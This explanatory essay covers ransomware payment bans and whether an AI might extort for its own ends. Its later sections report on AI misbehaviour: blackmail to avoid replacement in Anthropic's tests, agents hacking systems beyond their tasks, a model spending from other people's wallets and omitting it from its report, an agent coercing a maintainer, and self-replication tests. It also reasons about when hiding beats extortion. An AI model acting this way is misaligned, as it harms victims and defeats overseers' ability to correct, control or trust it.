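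Shortland returned to the subject in *We Know You Can Pay a Million*, a 2026 book on ransomware. According to *Hackers beware* (Gibson, 2026), the book argues for making the crime harder and less profitable at every stage, from recruiting hackers to collecting the ransom. Shortland compares ransomware to Covid-19, which people can limit and live with but cannot eliminate. On that view, a rule about payments should be one measure among many.

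### The law in December 2026

The UK is preparing the broadest ban so far. On 3 December 2026 the government said it would forbid public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), the ban will cover schools, councils, hospitals, power stations and transport hubs. It is not yet law, but ministers intend to include it in the National Security Bill.

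Other companies will remain free to pay. Medium and large organisations will have to report an attack within 72 hours and again after 28 days. An earlier plan would have made victims tell officials before paying, so that the government could stop payments that broke sanctions. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, found no mention of this requirement in the new announcement. Victims will have to disclose a payment only after making it.

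In the United States, private companies can generally pay ransoms unless sanctions forbid it. North Carolina, Florida and Tennessee restrict payments by public bodies, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Dear Mary* (2024). *Ohio law to require local governments to formally approve ransomware payments* (Dissent, 2025) describes a milder rule.

| Place | Who may not pay | Status |
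|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Public bodies and critical infrastructure | Announced, awaiting legislation |
| North Carolina | State agencies and local governments | In force |
| Florida | State agencies, counties and municipalities | In force |
| Ohio | Nobody, but local governments must approve any payment in a public meeting | In force |
| Countries in the joint pledge | Institutions of the national government | Political promise, with exceptions |

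North Carolina goes furthest in one respect, as its General Statutes' *State entities and ransomware payments* forbids public bodies even to communicate with the attackers. This removes the temptation to pay, but it also rules out talking to a gang without meaning to pay it, which negotiators often do to gain time or find out what it has stolen.

In November 2023 the Counter Ransomware Initiative, a group of governments convened by the United States, agreed that institutions under national governments should not pay ransoms. Its *CRI joint statement on ransomware payments* (2023) lists 46 countries, including Costa Rica, and the police organisation Interpol. In the United States the pledge applies only to the federal government, and it allows payment in an emergency, as the law firm Pillsbury noted. The initiative had grown to 74 members by October 2025, according to its *Our Shared Vision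 and Commitment* (2025).

### Would a ban work?

Supporters of a ban start from *F*. Each victim has a private reason to pay, but together their payments keep the criminals in business, so a rule that binds everybody could leave all victims better off. A ban also strengthens each victim's bargaining position, because a gang gains little by frightening a hospital manager who cannot legally pay.

A payment ban may change behavior most among public bodies. In Sophos's survey, 72% of the state and local governments whose data was encrypted had paid, more than in any other sector. Most of the 17 countries surveyed do not forbid such payments, so the figure is only weak evidence of whether existing bans work.

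Laws against paying kidnappers offer a partial precedent. In 1991 Italy began freezing the assets of kidnapped people's families so that they could not pay. Kidnappings fell sharply afterwards, though police had also become better at catching kidnappers, and some families apparently paid in secret. Colombia banned payments in 1993, but its constitutional court struck down much of the law, holding that the state could not punish people for paying to save a life. A hospital director who broke a ransomware payment ban during an emergency would have a similar defence, at least with the public.

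The main practical objection is that criminals may not know, when they attack, that the victim is banned from paying. Many ransomware gangs attack whatever they can get into and look up the victim's name later. The British government will tell infrastructure operators that the ban covers them, but it will not publish a full list, for security reasons. Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who cannot tell whether a victim is allowed to pay, and the government did not answer. Hospitals and councils are easy to recognise, so the problem mostly concerns private companies that run a port or a pipeline.

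If the ban covers 15% of the organisations that a gang might hit, and all of them obey, a gang that cannot tell which ones are covered loses about 15% of its British income. That is unlikely to make it stop. A gang that can tell will turn to companies that are still allowed to pay. Slaughter and May's *Will you have to report paying a ransom* raises this possibility for the rest of the private sector. The government might still see that as an improvement, since closing a furniture factory does less harm than closing a hospital.

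AI makes deterrence harder because it lowers the cost of trying. Criminals often buy access to a network that someone else has already broken into. The average price of that access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to figures from the security company Darkweb IQ reported by The Record. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on the UK's hardest test network cost $168, which would bring the total for one attempt to about $607. With a median payment of $150,000, an attacker would break even if about one victim in 250 paid. This calculation leaves out the criminals' labour, money laundering and the risk of prison, and real networks differ from test networks. Still, a ban that cut the payment rate from 19% to 5% would leave attackers a large profit.

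The most serious objection to a ban is that some victims cannot recover without the key. Mondaq's *UK government looks set to introduce ransomware payment ban and mandatory reporting* warns that an attack on critical infrastructure could cause prolonged disruption under a ban, and says the intended deterrent effect is untested. A government that forbids payment therefore has a duty to help victims recover. The £90 million that accompanies the British ban is for small and medium-sized businesses, most of which the ban does not cover. Other money is going to national defences, but a fund to help hospitals recover from attacks would have been more persuasive.

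A ban on ransom payments looks worth trying for organizations with tested backups and government support. It is much less convincing for a hospital that has neither, and a secret payment through an intermediary would be hard to rule out.

### If the victim is a country

Colonial Pipeline and Costa Rica's finance ministry each faced an attacker with an ordinary criminal's resources. In the full scenario, an AI would hit many essential services at once, which changes both sides of the payment rule.

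Attacking many victims at once would probably raise the total paid, even if most refused. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, told Bloomberg Tax that attackers who could hit 10,000 targets instead of 1,000 would naturally want to. If 19% of 10,000 victims paid the median of $150,000, the attacker would collect $285 million without needing any government to agree. That is about a third of the ransomware payments Chainalysis traced for 2025.

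But individual victims might have less reason to pay. Recovery specialists would be in short supply, so a decryption key would help each victim more slowly. Some victims would wait for the state to rescue them. If a single key unlocked everyone's systems, each victim would prefer that someone else buy it.

In July 2021, the REvil gang used software from the American company Kaseya to lock the computers of up to 1,500 businesses. It offered a single key to unlock them all for $70 million, or about $47,000 per business. Kaseya said it never paid. It received a working key about three weeks after the attack, and the Washington Post reported that the FBI had secretly held one for much of that time while it prepared an operation against the gang. A single key makes a collective payment simple, but it also means that police who steal the key can unlock every victim's computers without a payment.

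A ransom demand on a government is less likely to succeed than the same demand spread over companies. A government will face the next extortionist too, so it has to count much more of *F*. It has often promised publicly not to pay, and it can borrow to cover the losses or send spies and soldiers after the attacker. Ireland and Costa Rica both refused to pay even though the ransom was small compared with the damage. By the victim's rule, Costa Rica should have paid $20 million to avert a $125 million loss if it thought paying had more than a 16% chance of working.

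A government's resolve not to pay has limits. GovAI's blackout would cost $100 billion. If paying had even a 1% chance of averting that loss, the rule would justify a ransom of up to $1 billion. A cabinet might well decide that its pledge was meant for ordinary times, and a parliament that passed a ban can quickly repeal it. An attacker who expected this would be less deterred by the ban. But a billion-dollar payment would also encourage more extortion than any previous ransom, which would increase *F*.

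People are more willing to pay a ransom when lives are in danger, but a hospital that pays for a decryption key will get it too late to help the patients most at risk on the first night. Paying would help immediately only if the attacker could end the harm by stopping, for example if repeated interference were keeping a power line switched off. Officials might then pay very quickly, without time to test whether the attacker was telling the truth.

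The clearest reason payment is less likely is that the attacker has no reputation to protect. An established gang that earns $50 million a year would lose future payments if victims heard that its decryption keys don't work, so cheating one victim out of $1 million isn't worth it. Someone who extorts a whole country may never do it again and has no future payments to protect, so their best move after the first payment may be to demand a second. The victim can't go to court, and no insurer or local strongman guarantees the deal.

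A government could pay in stages to reduce the risk of losing the whole ransom without getting the power back. If an attacker demanded $500 million to restore ten regions, the government might offer $50 million for the first and wait to see whether the power returned before paying more. But the attacker would have a strong reason never to release the last region, because holding it would be their only protection against arrest or a military strike. The attacker might also be able to cut power to a restored region again until engineers found and closed the way in.

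## An AI that demands a ransom for itself: the written scenarios

Every ransom demand described so far had a person behind it, including JadePuffer's, where an AI wrote the note. Nobody has publicly reported an AI demanding a ransom for its own purposes. The reasons to expect this to happen come from written scenarios, tests in invented situations, and a few real incidents in which AI agents did things nobody had allowed.

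A ransom demand that an AI made for itself might be hard to recognise. Ransom notes come from anonymous addresses, and Sysdig needed planted text even to show that an AI was carrying out JadePuffer's attack. A criminal might also pose as a runaway AI to seem more frightening.

### A physics search that gets out of hand

In 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote four vignettes about how an AI of around 2030 might cause a catastrophe. He imagined a model that was far better than people at programming and hacking and about as good as they are at planning. It could also think five times as fast as a person and copy itself.

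In one vignette, developers train the model to look things up when this helps with a task. A user then asks it to collect everything known about physics. It stops after five or ten facts, so the user has it continue in a loop for weeks. A language model bases each step on what it has already written, so a long record of looking things up makes it more likely to keep doing so. Eventually this habit, which Steinhardt calls a drive, outweighs the model's safety training.

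The model works out that it could collect information faster with more computers, so it breaks into small data centres or huge numbers of private machines and runs thousands of copies of itself. Because people would notice and shut it down, ending the search, it first disables power grids, communications and defence systems. Steinhardt calculated that the copies could do 50 years of thinking in a week, roughly as much as 2,500 people could do in the same week, and would use that thinking to find zero-days.

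In the physics search, the AI causes blackouts to stop people from interfering. It makes no demands and has no reason to end the blackouts, so the attack is sabotage. For it to be extortion, the AI would have to offer to restore the power if people let it continue. The only threat in the four vignettes comes from human terrorists.

Steinhardt thought each vignette was too specific to be likely, and gave a 3% to 20% chance that something like it was possible. After working through the details, Steinhardt thought hacking looked harder than expected and moderately lowered the estimated risk of catastrophe. Engineers Steinhardt consulted said a large model would run about a thousand times less efficiently across hijacked home computers than on specialised chips. At that efficiency, 10 million home computers of the kind Steinhardt assumed for 2030 would run only about 225 copies of the model at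 human speed. A data centre would suit the AI much better, but the largest ones are heavily guarded.

AI has gained the hacking skill sooner than the vignette assumed, since OpenAI's Astra models took over the UK government's hardest test network in every run they completed. Something like the start of the story has also happened. In September 2026 the nonprofit Transluce reported that OpenAI agents had tried to hack public databases and an Australian government website to complete basic research tasks (Grigera Naón, 2026, *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*). Outside tests, nobody has reported an agent going on to fill hacked computers with copies of itself.

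### Gaining money and power without a body

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs no cleverer than people could overpower them by outnumbering them. Training a model takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ a second. On those assumptions, the computing used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year.

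Those copies would need somewhere to run that was safe from the computers' owners. Karnofsky suggested that AIs could earn money through research or trading and rent servers without appearing in person. They could also recruit people through promises, deception or blackmail, and have them rent property in their own names. Or they could stay on a company's machines and fake the work they were supposed to do. Karnofsky accepted that people could unplug servers, but expected a large population of AIs to find a way round this.

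In Karnofsky's essay, AIs would use blackmail to control a few useful people, such as a company's chief executive. Holding a whole society to ransom would attract attention that the AIs are trying to avoid. Karnofsky argues only about what such AIs could do. He assumes, without giving reasons, that they would turn against people and cooperate with each other.

Some of the abilities it describes now exist on a small scale. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI agent that runs a profitable shop inside an office. Running a shop that people have set up and supervise is much easier than secretly earning enough to rent a data centre.

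### What an AI might ask for

An AI could demand something because it would help with an ordinary task, even if the AI had no greed or fear of death. Researchers call this kind of aim an instrumental goal.

An agent that has to get an app running may need money for fees and servers. One that has to search through a lot of information, like the model in Steinhardt's vignette, can do it faster with more computing power. Almost any task gives an agent a reason to avoid being shut down, because it can't finish the work once it has been switched off. An agent won't necessarily act on these reasons, and most agents that run out of money or time report that they could not finish.

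The demands also differ in how easily a victim could meet them. A company can meet a demand for money with one payment. A cloud provider could supply computing power, but it would have to keep doing so, and it would know which machines the AI was using.

Victims could never permanently satisfy a demand not to shut the AI down, because they could agree today and shut it down next month. The AI would therefore have to trust them as well as persuade them to trust it. Like a human attacker who keeps control of one region as protection, it could not credibly offer to restore everything.

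### Blackmail in tests and pressure in real life

The best-known evidence that an AI might use extortion comes from tests that Anthropic ran in 2025. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) describes one in which Claude Opus 4 read in invented emails that a new system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement. Models from other companies also used blackmail in similar tests.

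Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of test runs, but that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in the same test. The company thinks the behaviour came mainly from the models' initial training, and that later safety training, mostly on chat, failed to remove it in models that used tools. Training a model on examples of good behaviour in very similar situations cut its misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the values behind the choice, the rate fell to 3%.

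The tests are weak evidence about the full scenario because they left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and it only had to write an email to one person. The later perfect scores are not conclusive either, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic says its checks cannot yet rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports a real case from July 2026, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without being told to.

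A smaller incident in February 2026 came closer to extortion. An agent called MJ Rathbun offered a minor speed improvement to Matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts, and Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, rejected the change. According to the programmer Willison (2026), the agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Lynch and colleagues describe the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing the decision.

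But the agent published its attack immediately instead of threatening to, which left it little to bargain with. Its goal was apparently to get its code accepted, which is ordinary for a programming agent. It didn't ask for money or its own survival.

### Why reveal the attack?

An AI that sends a ransom demand alerts its victim that something is wrong. If it stays hidden, it can keep using the victim's computers or money. If it gains *v* dollars a week this way and has a chance *d* of being discovered each week, it will gain about *v*/*d* on average before somebody finds it. If *v* is $10,000 and *d* is 2%, that comes to $500,000.

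If 19% of victims pay, as among Coveware's clients, a ransom demand would have to exceed $2.6 million to bring in as much on average, and making it would end the secrecy even if the victim refused. All of these figures except the 19% are invented, but they show why a patient AI would usually have little reason to extort anyone.

If the AI learns that its developer will shut it down in a week, it can gain only another $10,000 by staying hidden, and demanding more than about $53,000 starts to look better. Extortion is therefore most tempting as a last resort, and Anthropic's tests put the model in that position. But an AI with a week left would have little time to prepare an attack on a power grid or hundreds of hospitals, so it would more likely threaten one person or company.

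### Why not just steal?

An AI that needs money can try to take it without negotiating. In June 2026 an OpenAI research model had to get a trading app working on a test version of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. It needed tokens to pay the fees but had no permission to spend any. After failing to get free tokens, it checked 362 wallets whose passwords were public and used a wallet that had enough.

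The tokens were almost worthless, but the model left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI found it only in an audit three months later, Grigera Naón reports. Internal logs showed that the model had considered whether it had permission and decided the spending was acceptable because the password was public and the tokens had no cash value. Unlike a ransom demand, the spending did not require finding a victim or waiting for an answer. Theft has the same advantage when the sums are large, since North Korea's hackers have earned far more from it than from the WannaCry ransomware.

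By mid-October OpenAI's public list of such behaviour had 19 entries, from looking at data without permission to making unauthorised changes in business systems. Grigera Naón's account of the list includes no ransom demand.

Theft works less well when the AI needs a decision from people. Stolen money doesn't oblige a developer to keep a model running or a volunteer to accept its code. Extortion is therefore more plausible for demands about shutdown than for demands about money. It would make most sense for the AI to address such a demand to its developer or a government, because a hospital has no say in whether a model keeps running. The AI could attack hospitals to pressure the developer, but the government might then order the shutdown whatever the developer wanted.

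### Somewhere to run

An AI waiting for a ransom could try to copy itself elsewhere to avoid being switched off. AISI's early RepliBench tests split this into 86 tasks, such as obtaining resources and copying a model. The five models AISI tested posed no credible threat of spreading on their own, but they completed many of the tasks and were improving rapidly.

In 2026 Palisade Research's test agents broke into vulnerable machines, copied their own parameters (the numbers that make up a model) onto them, and launched working copies that could continue the attack, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warned that it may soon be impossible to shut down a rogue AI. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly said the test machines were poorly defended (Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*).

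A copy small enough to hide on ordinary machines will usually be less capable than the strongest models. Anthropic suggests that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves onto household devices such as smart ovens. Such a network might be hard to clean up, but it would be poorly suited to running a model that could attack a well-defended power company.

An agent can also spread without copying the model it runs on. *Personality self-replicators* points out that agents built with OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents, consist of a few text files and rely on a separate model. The files are easy to copy, but if the model belongs to a commercial provider, the provider can cut off access. Researchers have built a prototype worm that avoids this problem by running freely available models on the machines it takes over.

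RAND found that switching off the internet is not a reliable answer, so defenders would have to track down the AI's copies. The AI's developer would want to switch it off immediately, but a hospital waiting for a decryption key might want it to keep running until the key arrived.

### People with the same tools

The experts interviewed by Live Science worried more about criminals using AI agents than about an AI getting out of control, and the record so far supports them. Criminals already want money, know how to launder it, and can choose victims likely to pay. They can use a capable model for extortion even if it has no tendency to act on its own.

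A person may start an attack that an AI agent then continues unsupervised. The anonymous owner of the AI agent MJ Rathbun later said it was a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The owner had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. According to Shambaugh's follow-up post, copied on Longterm Wiki, the owner did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after its attack. A criminal could just as easily tell an agent to make money and then stop paying attention.

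Steinhardt considered a story of this type more plausible than the physics search. In it, a government sends an AI to attack one target and lets it copy itself onto hacked machines. Some copies lose the restriction to that target, spread across much of the world and keep finding new ways into repaired computers. Arresting the people who started such an attack would not stop it, and they could not end it in return for a ransom.
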